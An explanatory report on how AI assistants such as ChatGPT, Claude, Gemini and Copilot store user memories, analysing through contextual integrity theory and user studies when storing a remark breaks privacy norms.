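# What users expect an AI assistant to remember, and how to show them what it has stored

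## How an AI assistant remembers its user

Memory in an AI assistant is the set of features that carry information about a user from one conversation into later ones. Someone who mentions a gluten allergy to ChatGPT in March can ask for a restaurant in June and get gluten-free suggestions without mentioning the allergy again. OpenAI began testing such a feature in ChatGPT in February 2024. By late 2026, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot had their own versions, and memory was usually on by default.

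Assistants now store much of what they remember without being asked, which raises two questions. The first is when this violates users' expectations, either because they did not think the assistant would keep something or because they think it should not have. The second is whether letting users see and edit what is stored is enough for them to oversee what the assistant carries forward. The second question becomes more important as assistants turn into agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and may act on a stored note many steps after anyone last looked at it.

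### The model itself keeps nothing

An assistant's replies come from a language model, a program made up of a very large collection of numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters, and they don't change during a conversation. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, a guide for the law firm ZwillGen, point out that this is true even within a single chat, so the application usually sends the earlier messages, or a summary of them, back to the model with each new one. They cite the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared the model's condition to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories.

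A model's context window is the text it can take in at one time. It holds the current conversation plus whatever the application adds, and each new conversation starts with a fresh window. In this report, memory means text that the application keeps outside the model and later copies into the window.

Training on user data differs from memory, though people easily confuse the two. When a company trains on a chat, that chat becomes one of a vast number of examples used to adjust the parameters of a future model that serves everybody. A memory remains text attached to one account. It is typically stored where a company can search it, as Loomba and Leong note, whereas the contents of a trained model are opaque.

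According to OpenAI's current help article, *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use both chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. That setting is separate from the memory controls. Microsoft also treats personalization and training as separate choices in Copilot. So turning memory off does not opt a user out of training, and an assistant may still remember a lot about someone who has opted out.

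### One remark in four steps

If a user planning a birthday tells an assistant that they can't eat gluten and need a cake recipe, four things have to happen before that remark can affect a conversation three months later.

The first is a memory write, in which the assistant stores something from a conversation so that it can affect later ones. The user can request a write by saying "remember that". In a system-initiated write, the user doesn't ask, and the system judges that a remark will matter again, either during the conversation or later, when a background process goes through old chats. In both cases a model usually writes the entry, which may not match what the user said. For example, "can't eat gluten" could become "has coeliac disease", which the user never said. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a good bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and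 a system that infers too much and concludes that the user is no longer allergic.

The application then stores the text under the user's account, perhaps as one line in a list, a short file about food, or a sentence in a running summary. Stored text becomes outdated, so it needs updating. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which describes the company's newest memory system, gives the example of a user's trip to Singapore in July. After July, the system should change the entry to say that the user has been there. Otherwise, a user who is home in California and wants late takeaway gets a list of places in Singapore. Microsoft writes that Copilot merges related memories and updates outdated ones. This is useful, but it means that an entry can change after the user last checked it.

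When the user asks for a dinner recommendation in June, the application has to retrieve the right text. If the store is small, the application can insert all of it every time. If the store is large, the application has to select from it, often using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. Embeddings let software match a question about dinner with a note about gluten even though the two share no words. Selection is still necessary even with bigger context windows. Google says in a paper on personalization in Gemini that its Gemini 3 model has a window of one million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and that a person's emails and photos alone often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Its software therefore selects relevant pieces and puts them in the window.

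In the last step, the model receives the new question together with the retrieved note and writes an answer that fits both. Remembered details can also appear outside the reply. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use them to word a web search, for instance by adding a dietary preference to a restaurant query.

Failures at any of these steps can look much the same to the user. A strange recommendation may come from an entry that was false when the system wrote it, one that has since become outdated, or one that is true but irrelevant to the request.

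### The kinds of memory

Saved memories are short, separate entries about the user, usually shown as a list. Typical entries, such as those in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, record that the user teaches English or doesn't own a car. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat in ChatGPT does not delete the saved memories made from it.

Chat-history recall draws on past conversations instead of a list of entries. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. OpenAI advises people to use saved memories for anything they want the assistant to always remember, since chat-history recall does not cover every detail.

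An AI assistant can recall earlier chats in two ways. The first is to search the chats themselves. Claude does this for paying users when they ask about an earlier discussion, and the search appears in the conversation as a visible step, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The second is to have a model summarize many chats and supply material from that summary later. An older version of Claude's memory, which some Enterprise customers still have, rewrites one summary every 24 hours and adds it to each new conversation outside a project. Unlike a search, which returns what the user typed, a summary returns a model's interpretation of it, in wording the user may never have seen.

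Project memory differs from all of these in scope, meaning where a stored item is supposed to apply. A project is a folder of related chats. With ChatGPT's project-only memory, chats in a project can refer to each other but to nothing outside it, and outside chats cannot refer to them. Claude gives every project a separate memory. If the user typed the gluten remark in a project called "Mum's 70th", it would stay in that project.

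Coding agents also use plain text files. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, takes instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. According to MemoryPlugin's *How Claude Remembers You Now*, the user writes this file, the agent loads it at the start of every session, and it is separate from the automatic memory in the Claude app. Some agents keep a second file, commonly named MEMORY.md, where they record their own conclusions for later use. Custom instructions in ChatGPT are similar to CLAUDE.md because the user writes them directly.

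Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini also offer chats that are meant to leave no trace in memory, called incognito chats in Claude and temporary chats in the other two. A temporary chat in ChatGPT creates no memories, but it can still use existing ones unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" before starting.

### From a short list to a background process, 2024–2026

OpenAI announced ChatGPT's memory on 13 February 2024, as a test with a small portion of its users. According to the launch post, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users could from the start ask the assistant to remember something or let it pick up details itself. OpenAI also promised to steer ChatGPT away from storing sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asked. It launched the feature more widely in April, and by September 2024 both free and paying users had it, along with a notice whenever the assistant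 updated its memory. OpenAI now says that early system depended on strong cues, mainly an instruction to remember, and compares it to a person who takes a few notes and forgets everything else.

The larger change came on 10 April 2025, when OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a subscriber's past conversations. The feature relied on the first version of what the company calls dreaming, a background process that writes memories from chat history without being asked. VentureBeat reported that recall was becoming the default and that the settings page would not show this material the way it showed saved memories. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, expected many people to love the feature but declined to use it because he didn't want past chats to affect the answers he got from a work tool.

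Rivals were adding memory at the same time. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026), an essay on how companies market memory, dates Gemini's saved entries to November 2024 and Copilot's memory to 4 April 2025, when Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, promised an assistant that "remembers not just what you said, but who you are". Some products began more cautiously. The first version of Claude's memory, in 2025, looked at old chats only when the user asked, and Anthropic gave privacy as the reason, according to TechRadar's *You can now give Claude access to memories of previous conversations*. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version built into Microsoft's office software, at first stored only what people explicitly told it to remember, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Finally Gets Memory*.

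Neither limit lasted. Syracuse University told its staff and students that Claude's automatic memory reached free and paying users in March 2026. Later that year, Anthropic announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that it had replaced the daily summary with short topic files that Claude writes during the chat. Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, now uses the same files when it runs in the cloud. The shared memory did not include Claude Code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*. Microsoft scheduled the general release of personalization from chat history in Microsoft 365 Copilot for mid-September to late October 2026.

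On 14 January 2026, Google launched Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini use a person's Gmail and Google Photos. Fortune (2026) gave the example of finding a license plate number in a photo. 9to5Google (2026) reported that Gemini's recall of past chats began to reach free users everywhere except Europe in late February. Bonifacic reported in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (2026) that OpenAI upgraded dreaming, its background process, on 4 June. The company had cut the computing cost of serving dreaming to free users roughly fivefold, which made it affordable to offer it to them as well.

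In 2026, users also became able to move memories between assistants. Anthropic released an import tool for Claude in early March, which VPNCentral's *Claude Memory Import Revolutionizes AI Switching* described as taking under a minute, and Google followed on 26 March. Google's *Make the switch* tells users to copy a ready-made prompt into their old assistant, then paste the resulting summary of their preferences and relationships into Gemini. They can also upload their entire chat history by following the steps in Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. Google's *ICYMI* (2026) was still promoting both methods on 19 November. An import adds an unusually large amount to memory, and the user requests it only as a whole. Gaertner observes that no person wrote the text pasted in Google's own demonstration, which the old assistant had assembled from months of passing remarks.

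### What the products store, and the defaults in late 2026

The information below comes from the companies' help pages and announcements. The source for Gemini's default is Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*.

| Product | What it stores or draws on | Default | According to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A continually updated summary, or a list of saved memories in the older version; also past chats, custom instructions, files and connected apps | Not stated for personal accounts; the newer memory is off in healthcare and regulated workspaces | OpenAI |
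| Claude | Topic files written during chats; a separate memory for each project | On for Free, Pro and Max plans; off for Team and Enterprise until an owner turns it on | Anthropic |
| Gemini | Entries the user saves, past chats, and data from connected Google apps | Memory setting on | Google |
| Copilot | Saved memories and key details from past chats | Saving on | Microsoft |

OpenAI's wording partly fills the gap in the ChatGPT row. When the company extended memory to past chats in 2025, it told users who had "already opted out" that nothing would change for them, which implies that memory was on by default.

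Describing memory as "on" also doesn't show what the default covers. Claude's memory is on for individuals, but by default it leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects. Anthropic also lists some things that Claude will not save even if the user asks, including government ID numbers and immigration status. Google asks Gemini users to opt in before the assistant can personalize answers from Gmail or Photos. Once they opt in, every new chat starts with Personal Intelligence switched on.

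Copilot's memory is the hardest to describe. Microsoft writes that Copilot asks before saving information that seems important, but in its article on chat history it writes that Copilot Memory collects key details from past conversations automatically. Both can be true, since saved memories and chat history have separate controls, but a user who has been asked once might reasonably assume that Copilot always asks. Microsoft also says that it may use chat history and saved memories to personalize advertising in the consumer app for people without a Microsoft 365 subscription. The setting for personalized advertising is separate from the one for memory.

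## When storing a fact breaks a privacy norm

Product settings determine whether an assistant stores a remark, but not whether it should. Researchers who study AI memory often use contextual integrity to answer that question. Helen Nissenbaum, a professor of information science at Cornell Tech, introduced the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). It holds that a practice respects privacy when personal information flows as the norms of its social setting require, even if the information isn't kept secret.

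Nissenbaum's 2004 article dealt with public surveillance, such as closed-circuit cameras. Existing theories of privacy handled these cases badly because people in public have already let others see them. Nissenbaum argued that both gathering information and passing it on have to suit the setting. This matters for memory because an assistant that stores a remark has gathered information, even if it never passes it on.

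Nissenbaum developed the theory in her 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*. Internet2, an American university networking consortium, has put extracts online. In them, she describes privacy as a right to live in a world where information mostly flows as we expect. She denies that it is a right to control personal information or restrict access to it.

### The five parameters

A context, in this theory, is a social sphere such as health care, education or work, with its own roles, activities, rules and, above all, purposes. To judge whether a flow of information fits its context, an evaluator has to specify five parameters. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum (2015) gives the example of a mortgage applicant who signs a waiver so that the bank can get their credit report from the credit bureau Equifax. The applicant is the subject, the person the information is about. Equifax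 is the sender, the bank is the recipient, and the type of information is whatever a credit report contains. The fifth parameter is the transmission principle, the condition under which the information passes from one party to another, which here is that the applicant has signed a waiver.

Nissenbaum uses the term "transmission principle" for a condition that governs the flow of information from one party to another. The condition may be that the recipient keeps the information in confidence, that the recipient needs to know it, that the law compels the sender to reveal it, or that the recipient pays for it. Consent is another such condition. In her view, people who define privacy as control over one's own information mistake one possible condition for the whole right.

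She also rejects the idea that some information is simply sensitive and the rest is not. It is proper for a patient's diagnosis to go to a doctor in confidence, but improper for the same diagnosis to go to an advertiser. If an evaluator leaves out any of the parameters, the description is ambiguous, and different people will fill it in differently.

Each context has entrenched norms for information flows, which are rules, often unwritten, that people there already follow. A new practice is a prima facie violation if it departs from those norms in who is involved, what type of information moves or on what condition. This creates a presumption against the practice, which a good enough case can overcome. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) bases that case on the interests of the people affected, general ethical and political values, and the purposes of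 the context. For example, doctors who report certain infectious diseases to public health officials depart from strict confidentiality, but their reports serve the purposes of health care.

Nissenbaum admits that the presumption makes the theory conservative. Critics could object that many norms became entrenched because they suited powerful people. She hopes the evaluation will expose such norms, though the burden of proof still falls on whoever wants a change.

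### Foreseeing a write and accepting it

A user's expectations can be predictive (what they believe the assistant will do) or normative (what they believe it ought to do). The two often coincide, since people learn what is acceptable partly by watching what others do. But a user can foresee that the assistant will store a fact and still have a legitimate complaint when it does.

Suppose someone tells a colleague they know to be a gossip about a job interview at another firm. If the colleague repeats the news and it reaches the boss, the colleague has wronged them, even though they aren't surprised. Confiding in a known gossip may mean accepting the risk, but it doesn't give the gossip permission to repeat the news. Taking an unlocked bicycle is theft for the same reason, even if the owner fully expected to lose it.

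A regular ChatGPT user may have seen enough memory notices to guess that the system will store a remark about their health, but make the remark anyway because they need help that evening. Expecting the system to store the remark gives them a chance to avoid it, but does not make storing it acceptable. Conversely, a user may be surprised that an assistant remembers their preference for metric units and have no objection.

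If normative expectations followed predictive ones, a company could abolish a privacy norm by breaking it openly for long enough. Nissenbaum found something close to this view in comments technology companies made around a 2012 White House privacy report. Google, for instance, wrote that new internet services drive rapid shifts in what consumers expect. She objects that, on this reading, a company's services shape people's expectations of privacy rather than the reverse. She adds that some expectations do not deserve to be met, so a user's sense of what an assistant ought to do is evidence of a norm, but not conclusive evidence.

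### The argument that the write itself is a breach

Most complaints about memory concern what an assistant later does with a stored fact. A stronger claim is that storing the fact can breach a norm before any other person or any later conversation has seen it. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A user tells an assistant something in order to get help with one task.
2. The setting attaches a condition to the remark, which is that the assistant may use it for that task.
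3. A memory write removes the condition, because the stored text becomes available in later conversations about other things. It may also open the way to new recipients, such as a relative who shares the account.
4. A practice that changes the condition or the recipients, against an entrenched norm, is a prima facie violation of contextual integrity.
5. The change happens when the system stores the text, not when it retrieves it.
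6. The write is therefore a prima facie violation, whatever happens afterwards.

The claim that memory removes the condition on which a user shared a fact has good support. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed disabled people about AI assistants and concluded that memory turns a temporary disclosure, tied to one task, into a lasting one that applies everywhere. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), on health privacy in ChatGPT, similarly describes how a passing question about a diagnosis can become a permanent trait in the user's profile without the system asking for confirmation at the time.

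The argument can cover some writes but not all, because not every remark comes with a condition that storing it would remove. Someone who writes "I'm a nurse, so skip the basics" may well hope the assistant will remember it. Users rarely state a condition, so an evaluator has to infer it from the setting.

In the claim that storing a fact breaks a privacy norm, the timing is the easiest part to dispute. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) gives the example of a person who shares health information to get health advice. The breach comes later, when the system uses that information to write an email to a colleague. The paper calls this contextual migration and treats the assistant's earlier possession of the information as legitimate. One person Taheri and colleagues interviewed said that they could not define in advance when a stored fact should apply. The researchers conclude from this that the norm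 "lives in the future context, not at the moment of capture". If they are right, storing a fact is neither proper nor improper until the assistant uses it.

Their own interviews suggest that this is too general. One participant did not want an assistant to save anything medical. Another was content for it to know about their skin problems but might not want it to remember questions about "feminine health". Neither preference depended on what a later conversation might be about. Both participants had a norm about keeping the information, in addition to any norm about using it.

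Some everyday privacy norms forbid keeping information, while others restrict only how it is used. A hotel clerk who copies a guest's passport number into a private notebook has done something wrong even if no one ever opens the notebook. A waiter who remembers a regular customer's order has done nothing wrong, though it might be tactless to mention last week's dinner for two in front of the customer's spouse. The argument that writing a fact to memory can itself break a norm therefore works only where the setting has a norm against keeping that information. Even there, the harm may be slight as long as the entry remains unread.

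### Objections about flow, norms and consent

A company could object that saving a fact to memory transfers no information, because the company already had the user's remark in its chat log. Nissenbaum has answered similar defenses of other technologies. Defenders of cameras in public places argue that any passer-by could already see the people being filmed. Nissenbaum replies that the cameras remove reciprocity, because people on camera can't see who is watching them, as they could on a street. She replies similarly to those who say that putting court records online changes nothing because the records were always public.

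With memory, too, the conditions on how a fact is used can change even though the same company holds it. Saving a fact to memory makes a difference even if the chat log already contains it, because the log stays in the conversation where the user put it, while a memory can enter any conversation and may outlast the chat it came from.

A sharper version of the objection relies on Nissenbaum's own definition of a flow as the passage of information from one party to another. An assistant that copies a line from a chat into a memory file has passed it to nobody. One possible reply is that the flow took place when the user made the remark, and the condition attached to it still binds the recipient. "In confidence" works like this, since a recipient can break a confidence only after hearing it. But the parallel is imperfect, because people break a confidence by telling someone else, which is a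 second flow, and storing a fact need not involve one.

The other reply is to amend Nissenbaum's theory. Anupam Datta, who worked with her on a formal version of it, has urged her to add the use of information as a parameter, because American privacy rules for health and finance mention use so often. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that she was "increasingly persuaded" that this might be necessary. The change would make it easier to fault an assistant for keeping a remark available for other purposes. Without it, the argument against storing the remark depends on assuming that the user meant it for the original task only.

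Nissenbaum's definition of a context implies that entrenched norms already apply to assistants with memory, even though ChatGPT's memory dates only from 2024. The 2012 White House report had proposed that companies should respect the context in which consumers provide data. Nissenbaum compared four readings of "context" (a technology platform, a business model, an industry and a social sphere) and defended only the last. On that reading, ChatGPT is no more a context than the telephone is. A person who asks it about a lump is dealing with their health, a person who asks it to word a complaint to a manager is dealing with work, and both spheres had norms long before chatbots.

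She also allows for flows that have no precedent. For these, an evaluator can map the five parameters and then go straight to the interests, values and purposes at stake.

This answer meets only part of the objection. Health care has norms for what a doctor or a receptionist may keep, but an AI assistant is neither. It might be more like a private secretary, whom people expect to remember things, or a stranger on a helpline, whom they expect to forget. The theory does not settle which comparison is right, and the choice can determine whether storing a fact breaks a norm. Still, some norms seem to be forming through use. Taheri and colleagues found that people could explain in detail what they would tell an assistant, for which task and in what words, but that their norms for the company behind it were vaguer and resembled their norms for institutions in general.

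A user who could have turned memory off has not necessarily consented to every fact it stores. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) identifies a basic flaw in this kind of consent, which is that it assumes people can understand all the relevant facts when they agree. A person who leaves memory on in January cannot know that they will mention a miscarriage in June, or how the stored note will describe it. If memory was on by default, they may never have chosen it.

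Consent matters much more when it is specific. A user who writes "remember that I take this medicine" has set the condition themselves, and an assistant that stores the fact is following it. So the objection is a good defense of storing facts when users ask for it, but a poor one when the system decides to store them.

### An email about fertility leave

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to help her write to her manager to request two weeks' leave for fertility treatment. She wants to say only enough to get the leave. Without her asking, the system stores the entry "User is undergoing fertility treatment." The table compares the parameters before and after the system stores this entry.

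| Parameter | While she drafts the email | After the write |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The employee, and perhaps her partner | The same |
| Sender | The employee | The employee; later also the assistant, if it repeats the fact |
| Recipient | The company that runs the assistant; the manager sees only what she sends | The company, and possibly anyone who reads a later answer or draft that uses the fact |
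| Type of information | The reason for one request | A standing fact about her health |
| Transmission principle | For help with this email | For any later conversation, until the entry changes or disappears |

When an assistant stores a fact, only the type of information and the transmission principle have definitely changed. Storing the fact makes new senders and recipients possible.

The norms of both work and health count against storing the fact. If a trusted colleague had helped with the wording, the employee would expect them to keep quiet about it, and she would be alarmed to find that they had opened a file on her treatment. Storing the fact is therefore a prima facie violation, and the remaining question is whether the benefits justify it.

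The main benefit of storing the fact is that she would not have to explain it again if she needed a second email. But it could appear in a draft of her annual self-assessment, or on her screen while she shares it in a meeting. If the treatment fails, a helpful reference to it months later would be painful. A manager who learned more than she had chosen to say might also pass her over for promotion, which would harm her interests and raise questions of fairness.

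Storing the fact can also undermine the purposes of the context in which it was shared. Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear that information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which damages health care. An employee who fears that the assistant will store what she tells it has a similar incentive to give a vague account, and get a worse email, or to do without its help. Since the assistant could provide nearly all of the benefit by keeping the fact inside that one chat, storing it for use in other chats is hard to justify, even if she expected it.

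Storing other facts from the same conversation would be easier to defend. "Prefers short, formal emails" is useful and does not reveal the treatment. The dates of her leave fall in between, because they would help with scheduling, but only until she is back at work.

A food allergy is also health information, but unlike the fertility treatment, it can be stored without breaking a privacy norm. A user who asks for a recipe without peanuts because of an allergy wants the assistant to remember it, just as people who tell a host about an allergy want the host to remember. The entry should still be used only where it is relevant, which excludes tasks like writing a cover letter. Many users want health information excluded from memory, but a rule that excludes all of it would also block some entries they want stored, such as this one.

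Suppose a user asks how to support a friend who has confided that her marriage is in trouble. The information is about the friend, and she shared it on the condition that it stay private. The user may already have strained that condition by telling the assistant, though many people would forgive a request for advice. Storing the fact goes further, because the secret stays on record after the advice has served its purpose. The user's consent cannot make this acceptable, even if she says "remember that", because the confidence is not hers to waive. The system may also attach the fact to the wrong person. In the study by Taheri and colleagues, a participant who did research for clients found that an assistant had begun to treat a client's details as the participant's own, and to treat the participant as an employee of organizations they had never worked for.

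In the last variation, a novelist asks for help with a scene in which the narrator remembers being abused as a child. The narrator is fictional, so there is no subject whose personal information needs protecting. An entry such as "is writing a novel whose narrator was abused as a child" records something about the user's work, and would probably help with the next chapter. But if the system stores "User experienced childhood abuse", it has created a serious claim about a real person. Taheri and colleagues describe an inferred attribute as a disclosure that the sender never made, and this one may also be false. If the novel is autobiographical, the entry is true, but the system has recorded as fact what the writer chose to present as fiction.

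### Measuring norms with vignettes

The verdicts on these cases rely on judgments about what people find acceptable, and researchers can test those judgments. Some build benchmarks from the theory to check whether models respect the boundaries between contexts. Others ask people directly, often with factorial vignettes, short scenarios whose details the researcher varies at random to see which details change people's answers.

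Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, gave 300 ChatGPT users in the United States 30 scenarios each in which someone shared the participant's ChatGPT conversations. The researchers varied seven factors: who received the conversations, where the recipient was, the purpose, which conversations were shared, whether the user had been asked or told, whether the data was anonymous, and whether software had removed identifying details. For example, an insurance company in China might receive conversations about health to personalize advertising. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the use was appropriate and that it would concern them, which produced 9,000 judgments on each question.

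Only the factors that describe conditions on the transfer had a statistically significant effect. The table gives the estimated changes in points.

| Change to the scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| User not informed, instead of asked for consent in advance | −4.15 | +2.42 |
| User informed but not asked | −0.37 (not significant) | +0.23 (not significant) |
| Data not anonymous | −1.36 | +1.12 (not significant) |
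| Identifying details left in | −2.03 | +2.33 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that the transmission principle matters most, and they emphasize asking people in advance. But their estimates suggest that knowing about the collection mattered more than being asked. People who were told about it rated it about as highly as people whose consent was sought.

The effects are also small. Removing all three safeguards lowered the appropriateness rating by about 7.5 points. Even with every safeguard in place, people rated the baseline scenario, in which a hospital receives the conversations to improve users' experience with AI, at only about 41, on the inappropriate side of the neutral point of 50.

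The recipient, the purpose and the type of conversation made no detectable difference, which fits poorly with contextual integrity. Earlier vignette studies by Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum had found that people pay attention to all five parameters. Tran and colleagues suggest that participants may object to any sharing of their chats, whoever receives them, or that the experiment did not vary the distinctions that matter to people. Fatigue could also have contributed, since each participant read 30 nearly identical paragraphs. The null result is therefore weak evidence that users see an insurer and a hospital as the same.

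The survey helps to separate the two senses of expectation, prediction and norm. On average, participants disagreed that their chats with bots would stay private (mean 40.0) and rated the sharing in the scenarios as inappropriate (mean 37.6). If people's norms simply followed their predictions, such pessimistic users should have been more tolerant of the sharing. However, these are averages over different questions, so they do not show that the same individuals held both views.

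The main limitation for memory is that every scenario involved giving chats to someone else, rather than an assistant storing a fact for later conversations with the same user. The closest evidence comes from another part of the survey, where participants said what they would let chatbots access in exchange for more personalized answers. Chat history scored 62.9, against 34.9 for search history and 16.6 for email. Participants were therefore willing, on average, to let a chatbot use their past chats for their own benefit, which is evidence against the view that storing a fact always breaks a norm. This result is more tentative because the researchers added these questions after registering their study plan. The sample was also entirely American, with higher proportions of men, Democrats and graduates than the country as a whole.

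### What disabled users said about disclosure

Interviews can capture things a rating scale misses, such as people's reasons. Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States who used AI assistants at least twice a week, or had done so before cutting back. The interviews lasted about an hour. Two researchers coded the transcripts and organized the findings by the parameters of contextual integrity.

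When asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, half the participants first described an instruction rather than a diagnosis. One blind user tells assistants that they use a screen reader and want no stray asterisks. Another participant had mentioned a wheelchair to find accessible outings but had never named the underlying condition, because the task didn't require it. In effect, these users were already limiting the type of information they shared to what the task needed. A system that turned "uses a screen reader" into "is blind" would remove that limit.

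The participants also differed over who they thought was receiving their information. Six found it easier to disclose to an assistant than to people, because it would not judge them and needed the facts. Three focused on the company that holds the data, and they told the assistant less than they would tell a person they trusted. The researchers argue that both groups had similar norms but applied them to different recipients. This makes the recipient row harder to fill in when analyzing a write, since the same stored fact can seem like a note kept by a discreet helper or a record held by a corporation. But two of the three who focused on the company were also among the lightest users, so the difference may partly reflect experience.

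Seven of the 12 participants welcomed memory because it spared them from explaining their needs again. The researchers write that for people who type slowly, this is a matter of accessibility and not just convenience. Any evaluation of whether to store a fact should consider this benefit, because a designer who weakens memory to protect privacy makes the assistant harder for these people to use.

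Stored facts also turned up where people did not want them. One participant had told an assistant that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. After that, whenever it suggested a glass of water before bed, it added that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. The same participant kept a separate nutrition persona, but when they asked about dinner out with a friend, the assistant objected that the restaurant didn't fit their diet.

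Two participants described norms for how the assistant should use a stored fact. Both wanted the fact to be relevant to the current request, and one also wanted the assistant to explain where the fact came from and why it was using it. When the interviewer suggested a control on each message that would let users choose whether the assistant remembered it, four of the eight participants who discussed the idea rejected it. One thought it would be frustrating because they could not predict when a fact would matter. Another said they rarely noticed when the assistant saved something, so they would not notice when it didn't.

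Twelve interviews can reveal kinds of reasoning but not how common they are, and most of these participants were comfortable with technology. The interviewer, who is disabled, sometimes gave examples from her own experience, which may have made participants more frank but could also have steered their answers. The study also relied on what participants had noticed and could recall, so it could not detect stored facts that they never saw. One participant, who had never told an assistant about their hearing loss, learned only during the interview that assistants keep memories.

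## What people think their assistant remembers

A mental model is a person's picture of how a system works. People use it to predict what the system will do and decide what to do themselves, though it leaves out most of the details and may be wrong. The idea comes from psychology, and privacy researchers use it to explain behavior that might otherwise look careless. Taheri and colleagues interviewed disabled users, one of whom didn't know that assistants kept memories and so had no reason to look for a memory page or open a temporary chat.

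*Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that people picture a complicated system as a few simpler parts, which leaves room for error. Its 21 interviews suggest that this simplification affects trust. Participants went through the steps of booking a hotel with ChatGPT, which used an extension from the travel company Expedia, and with Gemini, which used Google's own hotel search. They then drew where they thought their data went. Their models of the ChatGPT arrangement were simpler and more alike. Participants also trusted that arrangement more, although people generally trust a company's own services more than an outside firm's, possibly because a picture with few parts has few places where something could go wrong.

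### Four beliefs about memory

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 well-educated people in China, aged 19 to 27, about how they thought memory worked, with ChatGPT as the main example. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means looking up stored text and adding it to the model's context window. The researchers sorted the answers into four overlapping themes, so one person's remarks can appear under more than one.

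A substantial group thought that the assistant's memory lasted for a single conversation and disappeared when they closed the window. People who believe this open a new chat to reset the assistant when it gets stuck on a bad instruction. One participant complained that the assistant kept changing their code to fit the first requirement they had given it, and that they had to "start a completely new environment" to stop it.

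Opening a new chat clears the context window, which is enough if the bad instruction exists only in the old conversation. But if the system has also saved the instruction as a memory, it can still affect the new chat. Someone who thinks they have reset the assistant will then struggle to explain why the error came back. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, treats attempts to close, redirect or restart a conversation as evidence of how far users expect memory to extend. It suggests that designers can learn from this habit, since a user who keeps restarting may be trying to get away from something in an earlier conversation.

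Zhang and colleagues also argue that people who expect the assistant's memory to vanish will disclose more. This is plausible, but their interviews give it little support. Of the two participants they quote as holding this belief, one filtered out significant personal data before typing and the other worried about leaks of unpublished work. Both may have distrusted the company with their chats, regardless of what they thought the assistant could remember.

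Other participants thought that memory worked through training, with the company feeding their chats back into the model. A person who believes this has more to fear than someone who pictures a private list, because their words could surface in answers to strangers and couldn't be deleted. The safest response is to withhold the information. Many participants did withhold information, including bank card numbers, unpublished papers and home addresses, but Zhang and colleagues report these habits for the group as a whole, so it isn't clear that the belief about training caused them. Someone with this belief might also opt out of training and wrongly assume that the assistant will stop remembering them.

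A third group, often people with some technical experience, described memory as active processing. One said that the system adds the conversation so far to each new question, which is a good description of how a context window works. Another thought the model wrote its own summary. The most detailed account came from a participant who imagined the model picking out important points and placing them in a separate "memory", perhaps when the user asked it to. This is close to how saved memories work, although *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) detected such a request behind only 4% of 2,050 stored ChatGPT memories.

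Understanding the process better did not make these participants more comfortable with it. The one who described a summary feared that a system could identify a person by combining scattered facts, such as a school and a student number, and wanted no memory at all. The one who described a separate store doubted that deleting an entry in the app would remove it from the company's database. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but their answers are evidence against the assumption that explaining memory to users will reassure them.

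Many participants admitted that they didn't understand memory. One was unsure whether ChatGPT had a memory function. Another thought it meant uploading a document and getting answers that suited their preferences. Even an AI researcher in the group had never used memory. This uncertainty mostly leads people to do nothing. One participant, for example, had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it.

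### Beliefs about a product that keeps changing

Some of these beliefs may already have been out of date. Several participants listed ChatGPT 3.5 among the versions they had used, and for anyone whose experience came from before 2024, the assistant's memory did end with each conversation. The word "memory" adds to the confusion because it covers several mechanisms. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants mixed these up and sometimes described something other than RAG-based memory. A person who says that the assistant forgets everything between chats may be describing the context window correctly without knowing about the separate memory store.

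Two people could also hold opposite beliefs about what ChatGPT remembers and both be right about their own accounts. In May 2025, for example, only subscribers could use the feature OpenAI had introduced a month earlier that let ChatGPT recall past chats. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, relied on OpenAI's help page and a social media post because he could find no fuller announcement. An ordinary user who never looked for either had little chance of noticing the change.

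Accounts still differ, since OpenAI lets some users switch between the newer summary and the older list of saved memories. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* describes the newer version as worth reviewing. Someone who learned in 2024 to think of memory as a list of notes, with an alert for each addition, would now have to think of it as a text that the system rewrites in the background.

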